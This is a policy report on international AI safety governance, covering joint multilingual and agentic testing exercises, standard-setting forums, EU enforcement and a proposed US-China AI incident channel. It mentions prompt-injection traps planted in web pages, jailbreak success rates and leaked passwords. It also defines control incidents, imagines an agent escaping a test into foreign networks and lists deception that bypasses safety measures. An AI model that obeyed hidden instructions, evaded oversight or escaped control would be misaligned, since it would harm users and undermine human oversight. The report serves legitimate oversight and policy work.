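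The institutes did not always agree with each other either. More than 80% of the differences between verdicts in English and in other languages arose because the models gave different answers. The rest arose because reviewers judged similar answers differently. When asked how a "rogue agent" might disable copyright protection, one model gave similar answers in English and French, but only the French reviewer thought the answer was detailed enough to act on. In some tests, a model repeated a password it was supposed to keep secret, apparently by accident. The reviewer of the Chinese answers counted this as a successful attack, but the reviewer of the English answers did not.

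Canada's institute reviewed the Cantonese answers from the point of view of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. Law caused other differences. One prompt was meant to test whether a model would help infringe the copyright in T.S. Eliot's poetry, but that copyright expired in Canada in 2016. In South Korea, four reviewers often disagreed, and some changed their minds when they saw the same answer again.

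Such disagreements are a good reason to test together before turning the tests into standards. If France and Britain certified models separately, they could reach opposite verdicts on the same behaviour and never find out why. The exercise also showed that models can be tested in a country's language without that country's government taking part. Australia ran the Mandarin test, and Canada supplied reviewers for Telugu and Cantonese. However, a reviewer in Canada may not know what would count as harmful in Hong Kong or Hyderabad.

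The third exercise tested agents, which are systems that can use tools and carry out tasks by themselves. The network published the results at a meeting in Vancouver in July 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025). The United States again did not take part. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the details.

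Singapore led the half of the exercise that covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Two agents attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages, using simulated tools. Some tasks were openly criminal, while others were harmless but contained a trap, such as a web page with a hidden instruction to send the user's money to a stranger. Kenya's institute wrote ten of the fraud tasks.

One agent passed about 46% of the tasks on average and the other only 23%, much less than the models in the second exercise. This comparison is rough because the two exercises used different models and tasks. An agent could also fail without causing harm, by refusing a harmless request or using a tool incorrectly. Small gaps between languages mean little, since two percentage points is only about three tasks.

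Human reviewers disagreed with the automated judges in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the judge and the language. Some tasks had no obvious right answer. For example, reviewers could reasonably differ over whether an agent should send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the patient's name.

Britain, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran the other half, on cyberattacks. They gave two open models hacking puzzles from two public collections and varied one setting at a time. Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped analyse the results. The United States contributed indirectly, because its centre had built the version of one collection that the testers used.

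The choice of collection affected the success rate more than anything else. Changing the instructions or removing one of the agent's tools made no significant difference. Raising the "temperature", which makes a model's output more random, reduced one model's success but not the other's. Institutes that compare results therefore need to report the settings they used, especially if they find that one model is safer than another.

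Chance also affected the results. In the easier collection, one model solved 45 of the 79 puzzles on some attempts but not on others. If a model has a 50% chance of solving a puzzle and two institutes each test it once, there is a 50% chance that they will get opposite results (2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5), even if both run the test correctly. Uncertainty fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off, so five attempts may be a sensible minimum for similar tests.

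All but one of the main models in the three exercises had open weights, and most of the questions came from public collections. Kenya could therefore take part on nearly the same terms as Britain. But the exercises provide little evidence of how the ten members would handle an unreleased model or a secret weapons test, the cases that worry governments most.

### Which institutes can do the work?

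| Body | Money and staff | Legal power over developers | Access to models |
|---|---|---|---|
| British AI Security Institute | About $80 million a year; more than 100 staff when it was founded | None of its own | Unreleased American models, if Washington allows it |
| US centre | About $10 million a year | None of its own, but the White House can put pressure on companies | Unreleased models, under voluntary agreements |
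| EU AI Office | Enough technical staff to run cyber tests | Significant, under the EU's AI Act | Open models in the joint tests; its legal powers may secure more |
| Singapore's institute | Enough staff to lead joint tests in nine or ten languages | None of its own | Mostly open models in the joint tests |
| China AI Safety and Development Association | No apparent staff or budget of its own in mid-2025 | None | Only through its member organisations |

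The budget figures come from the Associated Press (2026), which reported in November that the US centre receives about $10 million a year, about one-eighth of what its British counterpart gets. The British institute started with £50 million a year. The entries on legal power are based on Adan and colleagues (2024), who wrote that the EU AI Office had significant regulatory authority and the other members did not.

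Britain has a much larger budget, but it depends on the United States for its most important work. In September 2026 Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration had told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British institute until US authorities judged them secure. Anthropic did not share the latest version of its Mythos model with the institute or explain why. The administration changed its mind in October, according to Rozen's *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says*.

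The British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said he was very confident that the institute could now test the latest models. But he also told Bloomberg that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (NDTV Profit, *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*). If the United States can cut off its best-equipped partner within weeks, other middle powers should not base their safety plans on early access to American models.

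They could partly protect themselves by becoming good at testing open models, which no foreign government can withhold after release. They could also work with the EU, whose legal powers do not depend on a company's goodwill. The United States benefits a lot from the British institute, whose staff examine American models at British expense. The American centre is one-eighth the size and would struggle to replace them.

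Most states have no institute and probably don't need one. Adan and colleagues warn that it could be wasteful for every country to set one up just to join the network, and mention regional institutes as an alternative. *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (Finlay, 2026) proposes linking the network to the UN's scientific panel, so that more countries could influence what the institutes measure. Wider influence would suit tests of language, fraud or bias, where outsiders know things that the network's members don't. It would be harder to justify for weapons tests, because the UN includes rivals from whom the network's members want to keep the test questions secret.

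### Should China take part?

Adan and colleagues propose three levels of membership so that the network doesn't have to choose between admitting China fully and shutting it out. Core members would be those with established institutes, and they would have full votes and access to everything the network shares. Associate members could join working groups and see some of the shared material but could not vote. Observers, including universities and companies, could contribute to particular projects.

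China might become an associate, or the network might invite individual Chinese organisations as observers. Adan and colleagues favour starting newcomers on projects with a fixed end date, so that a failed partnership would end by itself. Britain took a similarly limited approach at Bletchley, where Chinese officials attended some meetings but not others.

The China AI Safety and Development Association, founded after this proposal appeared, is only a partial counterpart to the other institutes. Singer and colleagues found that its main function was to represent China abroad. It did not test models, its website was only in English, and its address and telephone number were those of Tsinghua University in Beijing. Its leaders claimed government support, which Singer and colleagues found credible, but its exact relationship with the government was unclear. It could send well-connected experts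 to a meeting but might not be able to promise that a Chinese developer would hand over a model.

Several of its members do test models. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, part of a ministry, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory have both examined dangers such as models helping with chemical weapons. Singer and colleagues say the quality of Chinese evaluations is sometimes unclear, however. In July 2025 the Shanghai laboratory tested 18 models for seven kinds of serious risk and found biological and chemical dangers in most of them. A foreign institute would do better to approach these organisations directly for technical work.

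*America and China Can Make AI Safer* (Knight and Singer, 2026) suggests that the two countries share how they look for risks but not what they find. For example, they could discuss how to organise a red team, a group that attacks a model's safeguards to expose weaknesses, or when to use another AI model in place of human experts. They would not reveal the tricks that worked.

Knight and Singer apply the same principle to laboratory studies of biological risk. In these studies, people with different levels of training attempt a procedure with an AI model's help, and researchers check whether they do better than with published literature alone. The two governments could compare their safety rules and the harmless procedures they use as substitutes for dangerous ones. They would keep secret how their experts got the model to help and what knowledge would make a model unsafe.

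They argue that the United States needs this exchange because Chinese models are less well protected. In US government research, common jailbreaking methods drew harmful answers from models from the Chinese company DeepSeek 94% of the time, compared with 8% for similar American models. Those results are for older models, but they show why an American might want Chinese developers to test more thoroughly, since anyone in the United States can download an open Chinese model.

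The security objection is that methods and findings are hard to separate. Techniques for bringing out hidden abilities are dual use, and a detailed plan for a biological study shows which dangers its designers take seriously. Adan and colleagues accept that institutes may want to withhold such techniques from rivals. American companies might also stop cooperating with a network if they thought their test results could reach Beijing. There are legal obstacles too, since the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a member of the Chinese association, is on a US trade blacklist.

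Knight and Singer reply that the exchange can stay general enough to protect these secrets and still be useful. They would exclude anything that requires access to a model's inner workings and discuss tools that operate outside it, such as filters that block harmful answers. This limit is sensible, but if neither side reveals its findings, neither can tell whether the other's tests are any good. A laboratory could adopt all the recommended procedures, carry them out badly and report that its model was safe.

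To check, Chinese and foreign testers could borrow from the network's own exercises by running the same harmless test on the same open model and comparing their results. The test might cover fraud in Mandarin and English, where Chinese reviewers would have more to offer than Australian ones. A large difference in results would reveal a problem with somebody's method without exposing a secret model or a weapons question. This would be safer than giving China access to everything the network shares, and more informative than discussing general principles. The United States and China could still discuss more sensitive tests in their own talks.

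China may not want a lower rank in a group that the United States helped to found. The initiative that China's association presented in Paris in 2025 made the UN the central forum, with the safety institutes in a supporting role. Chinese laboratories may find it easier to join a single project, because Beijing would not have to accept associate membership.

Singapore's earlier work with the Beijing academy on red-teaming shows that a member of the network can do this without waiting for the others. Knight and Singer would also like Britain to act as a go-between, since its institute has the necessary expertise. But Britain has more to lose than Singapore. If Washington came to see Britain's contacts with Chinese testers as a security risk, it could again tell American companies to withhold their models.

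## Who should write the standards?

Written standards could prevent some of the disagreements the institutes found between their reviewers. If every tester used the same definition of a successful attack, a password a model repeated by accident would count the same way in Chinese and in English. But a standard is of little use unless companies and regulators outside the group that writes it also accept it.

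### Four kinds of standard

The word "standard" covers documents with very different purposes. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (Fort, 2024), a policy brief on which states should write standards together, uses Christopher Thomas and Florian Ostmann's classification of standards by purpose. Their classification has four kinds when slightly regrouped, with thresholds listed separately.

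- Shared terms and interfaces are common definitions, and technical formats that let systems from different makers work together.
- Management processes lay down who in a company is responsible for a risk and what steps they must take.
- Measurement methods describe how to run a test and report the result.
- Thresholds of acceptable risk state what result is good enough for a developer to train, release or go on using a model.

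Shared terms and interfaces become more useful with every new user. If ten institutes report incidents in the same format, 45 pairs can read each other's reports without converting them. An eleventh institute adds ten more pairs and takes nothing away from the others. Governments may argue about which format to choose, but after that they have little reason to keep anybody out.

Management processes require more agreement, though still not about how much danger to accept. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that developers following the code must assign four responsibilities: overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and providing assurance that the arrangements work. They must also give the people in these roles enough staff, money, information and computing power. Companies could assign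 these responsibilities whether they were cautious or reckless.

Experiments can settle many of the disputes about measurement methods. Developers have a commercial interest in common methods, because without them the same model can get different results in different countries. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic submitted models to the British institute but objected that its methods did not match those of its American counterpart.

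Experiments cannot determine where to set a threshold. According to Raconteur, the British institute tested 22 models with 1.8 million attempts at misuse and found more than 62,000 harmful behaviours, about one for every 29 attempts, and every model was vulnerable. Two governments could accept these figures and still disagree about whether to allow the models on the market. A threshold of zero harmful behaviours would ban all of them. Any other threshold requires weighing the possible harm against the models' benefits, and a government that believes it is in a race will probably value the benefits more. The trade-off between wide membership and demanding commitments is therefore sharpest for thresholds.

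### Who votes?

The main international forum for AI standards is ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, a joint subcommittee of two private organisations, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Each country sends one national standards body, and all have an equal vote, so Saudi Arabia's vote counts as much as the United States'. According to Fort, in August 2024 the subcommittee had 39 participating members and 26 observers, and it had published 31 AI standards and was working on 35 more.

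Work begins when the members approve a proposal, usually because companies want a standard on the subject. Experts in a working group then draft the standard and are supposed to put national interests aside. The national bodies try to reach consensus on the draft. Nobody has to follow the standard unless a law or contract refers to it.

Equal votes do not give every country equal influence, because companies hold much of the expertise. Fort warns that industry could capture the process, and suggests that safety institutes advise their national standards bodies on behalf of the public. The subcommittee is also slow. It normally revises a standard every five years, although it can start sooner. On that schedule, a standard published at the end of 2021, before ChatGPT existed, would not be revised until the end of 2026. Most of the finished standards are behind a paywall, which is a particular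 drawback for poorer states.

Europe's own standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are preparing technical standards to support the EU's AI Act. Their members are European national standards bodies, so neither the United States nor China has a vote, even though companies from both countries may want to sell under the resulting rules. CEN and CENELEC now have more time to finish. National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* explains that a July 2026 law postponed the main duties for high-risk AI, in areas such as employment and medical devices, to December 2027 and August 2028.

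In China, the state is more directly involved. A national committee, TC260, writes cybersecurity standards, including ones for generative AI, with help from companies and state institutes. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, uses such standards to decide which models companies may offer to the public.

China and the United States already write standards together in SC 42, which has published documents on AI terminology, risk management and the robustness of neural networks, and in the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency. Critics say the ITU's weak procedures let through poor or politically motivated proposals, and some major American companies have left. Fort considers ISO and IEC more promising for AI, partly because they are not intergovernmental bodies.

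### Three groups compared

Fort rates three groups of states on responsiveness, legitimacy and expertise. Responsiveness is the ability to keep up with changes in AI. Legitimacy depends on whether the relevant countries and other interested parties trust the process and took part in it. The ratings are one researcher's judgements and were not calculated from a formula.

The smallest group is the original signatories of the Seoul Declaration of May 2024: Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United States and the European Union. Fort rates it high on responsiveness and expertise but low on legitimacy. A few like-minded governments could work quickly and use their institutes' research, but China and others might reject the result as a rich countries' project. Fort thinks this group would be best at writing standards for management processes,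 measurement methods and safety thresholds, because its members have similar values and risk tolerance. It could later submit its work to SC 42. The main practical obstacle in 2024 was that most of the institutes, including Britain's, had no mandate to write standards.

If China is added, Fort rates the group medium on responsiveness and legitimacy and high on expertise. China might not want to join a forum full of American allies, so Fort also considers a version with only the United States and China. It would leave out most of the world, as well as companies and civil society, but other countries would probably copy a standard that both leading AI powers supported. This group would be best suited to management processes that build trust, such as plans for responding to and recovering from incidents. The main obstacle is American suspicion of China's conduct in international organisations.

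The largest group is the membership of SC 42, which Fort rates high on legitimacy and low on responsiveness and expertise. Its members know how to write standards, but most are general standards bodies without deep knowledge of AI. Fort would use it for shared terms and interfaces, which need as many users as possible. One of Fort's examples, common methods for interpretability, is less convincing. Fort acknowledges elsewhere in the brief that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) listed interpretability among the subjects that needed more scientific work before anyone could standardise them.

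Fort recommends that governments use all three side by side, with the safety institutes taking part in each to keep the standards consistent.

### After the change in American policy

Fort wrote in 2024, before Donald Trump returned to office. The case for the Seoul group has weakened most since then, because it depended on the members being like-minded. In September 2026 Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), while Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, wants the G20 to agree on human control of AI. The two governments also fell out over the British institute's access to American models. Thresholds, Fort's main example of what the group could agree on, may now be its hardest subject.

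The Seoul signatories also disagree about who should write standards. In September 2026, Finland and Norway launched a declaration asking UN members to consider a new institution that would set standards for frontier AI. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* reports that the leaders of Australia, Canada, Germany, Singapore and the European Commission signed it, while the United States, Britain and France did not. At least five of the eleven Seoul signatories therefore backed the declaration.

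Technical cooperation has survived better. The British institute still counts the American centre as a partner, and American officials have kept writing voluntary standards. On 16 October 2026, NIST and two security agencies published ten practices for handling incidents while developers train and test AI agents. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, NIST presented them as progress on a recommendation in the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. So the Seoul group can still work on measurement methods and management processes, as long as it lets each government decide how much risk to accept.

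The case for writing incident plans with China is stronger now that the United States has a text the two countries could discuss. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains the central term, a "control incident", in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the operator's rules or weaken human oversight. If an attacker tricks the agent with a hidden instruction, the resulting action counts as instructed, so it falls outside the definition. A Chinese official might well want to hear about such a case, since a hijacked agent can do just as much damage. The two sides would need to agree on whether to report these cases before either could rely on the other's reports.

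A global group can also move faster than Fort's rating suggests if it works outside the ISO process and asks little of its members. In September 2026 every G20 member, including China and Russia, endorsed the Carolina Principles, non-binding guidelines proposed by the United States. According to Eastland's *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech*, the principles favour separate rules for each sector, urge governments to consider the cost of delaying new products, and advise against new regulatory bodies for AI. That advice makes American support for a UN standards institution unlikely, but it doesn't prevent work in SC 42, which already exists and does not regulate anyone.

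### Which dangers count as "safety"?

Even the choice of terms can be political. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and Chinese rules for generative AI use it for political control as well as for protection from harm. The Cyberspace Administration released standards in March 2025 that took effect that November. According to the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and propaganda, they require developers to guard against 31 risks. Some would be familiar to a foreign safety institute, but the first on the list are violations of "core socialist values", including content that undermines national unity and social stability.

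The standard requires developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 questions for testing their models and to update it at least once a month. One of the main organisations behind the standard helped write a set of sample questions that treats campaigning for human rights as a possible threat to state power. When the China Media Project asked three Chinese chatbots in English to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture, two named none and instead praised the government's work. The third suggested some but also promoted official ones. A Chinese tester might pass the first two answers as safe, while a European tester would probably call them censorship.

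Some Western observers nevertheless believe that Chinese and foreign ideas of AI safety are converging, citing a safety pledge that 17 Chinese companies signed in December 2024. The China Media Project replies that ten of those companies also contributed to the standards, so they probably understood "safety" in the pledge to include political security. Both views could be right, because a company can worry about losing control of its models and also censor them. Testing three chatbots with a few questions gives little evidence of how well Chinese developers manage catastrophic risks.

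China and other countries could therefore agree on how to build a question bank, how often to update it and how to record the answers, while each chose its own questions and pass mark. A joint standard that only required models to pass a "safety" test would be worse than none, because it could give international approval to political censorship. A shared incident plan would be better if it named the events it covers, such as an agent copying itself without permission.

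### How Europe's rules reach other countries

A few states can write a standard that binds companies in many others, if those companies want to sell in the states that wrote it. Since leaving the EU, Britain has had no vote on its laws. But a British company must follow the AI Act if it puts an AI system on the EU market or if the system's output affects people in the EU, as Mondaq's *The EU's New AI Transparency Rules* explains. The company may have to change its products and its contracts with suppliers, and may find it cheaper to use the same procedures everywhere than to keep a separate set for the EU.

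Procurement can have a similar effect. A government or a large company can refuse to buy AI systems that do not meet a standard, even if the law does not require compliance. This affects only suppliers that want the contract, whereas a law can cover everyone in the market.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act, which is binding. Independent experts wrote the code after consulting companies and other groups, and the EU published it on 10 July 2025. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) describes its three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to the most advanced models, which the Act treats as possible sources of "systemic risk". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed the code.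 Developers that don't sign must show their compliance in some other way.

A newer EU code, on labelling AI-generated content, shows what a company gains by signing. According to Mondaq's *Commission Assesses Code Of Practice On Transparency Of AI-generated Content*, the Commission gave its opinion in July 2026 that businesses could rely on the code as an adequate way to meet their legal duties, but that signing was not conclusive proof of compliance. Regulators can therefore still investigate a company that signs and then ignores its promises.

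Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models and impose fines. Two days earlier, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reported how OpenAI said its safety, security and transparency work matched the code. An American developer was thus explaining its practices in terms of a European standard while its own government campaigned for lighter regulation.

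In late August the EU's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. The first went to some of the most advanced developers and covered security, independent evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. The second went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Arab48 adds that some recipients were Chinese companies, and that a request does not mean a company has broken the law. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself.

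The EU has substantial legal powers but few staff to use them. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that its evaluation unit had 36 people when the new powers began. Market access also gives the EU little influence over a developer that does not want European customers, or over a model that a company keeps for its own researchers. European rules are therefore a good way to spread management processes among companies that sell worldwide, but a poor substitute for an agreement with the governments of the countries where the most dangerous models are built.

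### The British proposals before Miami

Britain has a smaller market than the EU and no general AI law, so it has to persuade others to adopt its standards. It has tried this with a voluntary code on AI cybersecurity. In 2024 the UK government's *Call for Views on the Cyber Security of AI* announced a plan to take the code to a global standards organisation for further development. By January 2026 a minister was citing the code in the House of Lords as a British standard that others could follow, according to Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026).

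The AI Security Institute is now attempting something similar for frontier AI, taking on the standards role that Fort found missing in 2024. In October its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) proposed working with companies and other governments to develop good practice that could later inform formal standards. The institute said it did not want to impose requirements on developers. On 30 November the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) announced that the institute would publish details of new international standards for discussion before the G20 summit in Miami in December. The institute does not appear to have done so by 5 December.

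A letter that the institute sent to Burnham the day before the announcement indicates the standards' likely subjects. According to Inc. Russia's summary, the institute planned to release draft voluntary standards within weeks on monitoring advanced models, managing risks, and making automated AI research more transparent. Standards on automated research could fill a gap in rules based on market access, since the institute warns in the letter that companies use their strongest models internally for months before release and may never release some of them.

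These subjects mostly concern processes and measurement, on which the United States is more likely to cooperate. Because the drafts will be voluntary and require no new regulator, they should also be compatible with the Carolina Principles. Thresholds are harder to settle, even within Britain. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in British AI regulation, starting with the need to define harms and acceptable risks. In its letter, the institute says that developers currently decide for themselves how much danger is acceptable, and that outsiders often cannot check whether they keep to their own limits. Common monitoring standards would make such checks easier, but if the G20 adopts them without a threshold, each developer will still choose its own.

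## What can the United States and China agree on alone?

The United States and China can act without anyone else on a few subjects, because a warning, unlike a common standard, needs only a sender and a receiver. They have agreed that humans must control the use of nuclear weapons and promised to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. In early December 2026, that channel was probably still not working.

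### Why two may be enough

Suppose an American company's AI agent escapes from a test and breaks into the network of a Chinese power company. Chinese investigators might trace the intrusion to the United States and suspect a deliberate attack. The American company knows it was an accident, and if it has reported this to Washington, Washington can tell Beijing. No third government has this information or decides how Beijing will respond.

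Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats*, based on a Reuters report, describes plans for this kind of warning. Each side would tell the other if an autonomous system had done something that looked like an attack. In the worst case, automated systems in the two countries would respond to each other and start a conflict before people could intervene.

A state that sends a warning also benefits, because it may avoid retaliation for an attack it never ordered. Rivals can therefore agree on warnings more easily than on limits to development, where each side gives something up and may gain by cheating.

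Other states could add useful information. Australia, for example, could report what American agents had done on its networks, and Britain's AI Security Institute could help judge how serious an incident was. But China would probably be less willing to admit a fault in front of several American allies, and every extra member would have to agree on what counts as an incident.

The case for an agreement between only the United States and China is weaker for nuclear weapons. Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reported in 2024 that the United States had 1,770 operational warheads deployed and Russia 1,710, while the Pentagon estimated that China had about 500. A promise between Washington and Beijing to leave nuclear decisions to humans reduces the risk of an accidental war between them, but it leaves out Russia, which has more than three times as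 many warheads as China. Including Russia would probably mean linking the promise to talks on the number of weapons, which China has long resisted. Trump called for three-way arms control talks in September 2026, according to Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026).

### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The two governments recognised the need for official talks on AI in November 2023 and held the first in Geneva six months later, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025). The White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American side and treated the talks as a way to manage risk, while China seemed to see them more as a way to stabilise relations, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. McGuire, who led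 the National Security Council's work on AI and China under Joe Biden, later complained that American experts wanted to discuss safety while their Chinese counterparts wanted to discuss export controls.

The White House announced that Biden and Xi, meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024, had "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" and stressed the need to develop military AI prudently. Asia Financial reports that the official Chinese summary made the same point about nuclear weapons, and KIOS's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI and nuclear* (2024) reports that China had never said this before. Both governments have therefore confirmed the understanding on nuclear weapons in writing, but it is not a treaty and has no procedure for checking compliance.

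The official AI talks then stopped for about two years. When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he told reporters that he and Xi had discussed "possibly working together for guardrails" but gave no details, according to Tech Times' *Trump and Xi Signal AI Safety Protocol Talks* (2026). A few days later, the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed that the leaders had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI between their governments, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported.

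Bessent and He Lifeng held trade talks in New York on 20 September. China's commerce ministry counts the talks as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*. Xi arrived in Washington a few days later. Before meeting him, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. At the White House, Xi called on both countries to keep AI "always under human control", according to Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges ‘human control’ over AI* (2026).

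The two governments' written accounts of the Washington summit agree on the main points. The White House fact sheet, quoted in the Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announced a US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue on risks and benefits, another exchange by November, and an agreement to establish a channel for incidents. According to Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026), the Chinese release lists the same dialogue and channel, along with a promise by the two militaries to sign a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". The militaries do not appear to have signed it by early December.

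The two governments' accounts differ on what to call the technology. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, the White House announced that both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but the Chinese foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording. The difference has little practical importance by itself, but it shows why a reader should check both governments' statements before describing something as agreed.

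Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after VOA reported that the incident channel was not yet operational. Officials were due to work out the details there, but neither government seems to have announced that the channel had opened. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported that Xi asked for closer coordination against AI safety risks and repeated his call for human control. The Chinese account also included a joint pledge of more cooperation on AI. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported that the United States had not published its own account by the next day.

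Trump then told reporters that the two leaders had agreed on some "joint guardrails". *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) reports that he told Fox News both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". He did not say what the guardrails or regulations would require.

In a CNBC interview on 20 November, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. Xi's general call for human control is compatible with Bessent's account but does not confirm it.

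### What does an incident channel need?

In a 2024 essay excerpted in Homeland Security News Wire's *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, Christian Ruhl proposed the 1963 hotline between the United States and the Soviet Union as a model for AI, along with a 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents. The two countries opened the hotline after the Cuban missile crisis showed that ordinary diplomatic messages were too slow. Soviet diplomats in Washington had depended on a messenger to take their telegrams to Western Union. Leaders later used the hotline during the Six-Day War and after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

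A government can use such a line only if it knows about the incident. Lee and Hedlin write in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that no US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents. Some US states have such laws, but federal bills have stalled. A White House accord with the industry commits companies to finding and fixing safety problems, but it sets no deadline and does not require them to tell a regulator. A separate federal group, the Super Intelligence Force, is designing ways to report incidents but cannot make them mandatory.

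The Chinese government has more power than the US government to demand information from companies, and some of its rules already require incident reports. But Lee and Hedlin think that neither country's leading developers provide the information the channel would need.

The two governments must also agree on what counts as an incident. Experts interviewed by VOA after the September summit suggested several definitions. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026) offers another. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP) republished this Forbes article but does not necessarily endorse its views.

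| Proposal | Events that would count |
|---|---|
| Paul Triolo, technology policy consultant | An AI agent gains unauthorised access to websites or other online resources in either country |
| Kyle Chan, Brookings Institution | Serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital |
| Melanie Sisson, Brookings Institution | Accidents or unexpected behaviour during AI research, and deliberate attacks using AI |
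| Article republished by GCSP | Theft of model weights, harmful autonomous cyberattacks, failed biological safeguards, deception that bypasses safety measures, behaviour outside intended limits, or significant loss of control |

The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents would count under Triolo's definition, but might not under Chan's unless it did serious damage. Chan's higher threshold would keep the number of reports manageable, but a warning that arrives after a hospital has shut down is too late to prevent harm there. The phrase "behaviour outside intended limits", however, could cover thousands of minor failures.

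A better test for avoiding war might be whether the other government could notice an incident's effects and mistake them for an attack. This test would include a harmless intrusion into a military network but exclude a serious accident inside an American laboratory. The two governments could discuss laboratory accidents more slowly in their regular dialogue.

In a November speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations, Bessent described the channel as a way for each country to report serious incidents involving its own models. Reuters described a broader channel that included warnings about rogue AI detected anywhere in the world. Only the broader version would require Chinese officials to report a dangerous agent they discovered running in Brazil on an American model.

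The best-known proposed deadline for reporting is about 72 hours. The article republished by GCSP takes this from New York's RAISE Act, which sets a similar limit for companies, and argues that aviation, nuclear power and public health already work this way. But the proposal concerns reports from companies, so a warning between governments would come later. If a company took 72 hours to tell Washington and Washington took another 72 to tell Beijing, the warning would arrive after six days, which is soon enough to learn from an accident but much too late to prevent retaliation.

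Two deadlines would work better than one. A company could be required to notify its government within an hour or so of discovering that its AI system had entered a foreign network. That government could immediately send the other government a short message on what had happened, which systems were affected and whether the intrusion was continuing. A fuller technical report could follow within 72 hours. The first message would sometimes be wrong, so both governments would have to accept corrections without treating them as evidence of lying.

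Someone must be on duty to send and receive these messages. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told the Los Angeles Times that a hotline's usefulness would depend on who staffed it and how much priority each government gave it. The two governments have so far relied on direct contact between senior officials, which can work for planned talks, but an AI agent may cause trouble when Bessent is unavailable.

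Triolo suggests a dedicated technical staff, perhaps within existing safety institutions. The US Commerce Department's testing centre has relevant expertise but a small budget. China has no equivalent central body. According to Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, a Slovenian version of Lee and Hedlin's essay, some Chinese agencies lack technical capacity, while many of the best experts work at institutes that cannot force a company to show them its internal logs. China would therefore need an office with the authority to question companies and the skill to understand their answers. Sisson adds that both leaders should quickly learn of an incident affecting the control of nuclear weapons, so the office would also need a way to reach them at any hour.

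The receiving government could misuse a report. If an agent had broken in through an unknown software flaw, a detailed account would teach that government how to do the same. The risk is real because Anthropic's Mythos model found flaws in every major operating system and web browser in 2026, according to Tech Times. The sender could leave the method out of the first message and share it after the software's makers had fixed the flaw.

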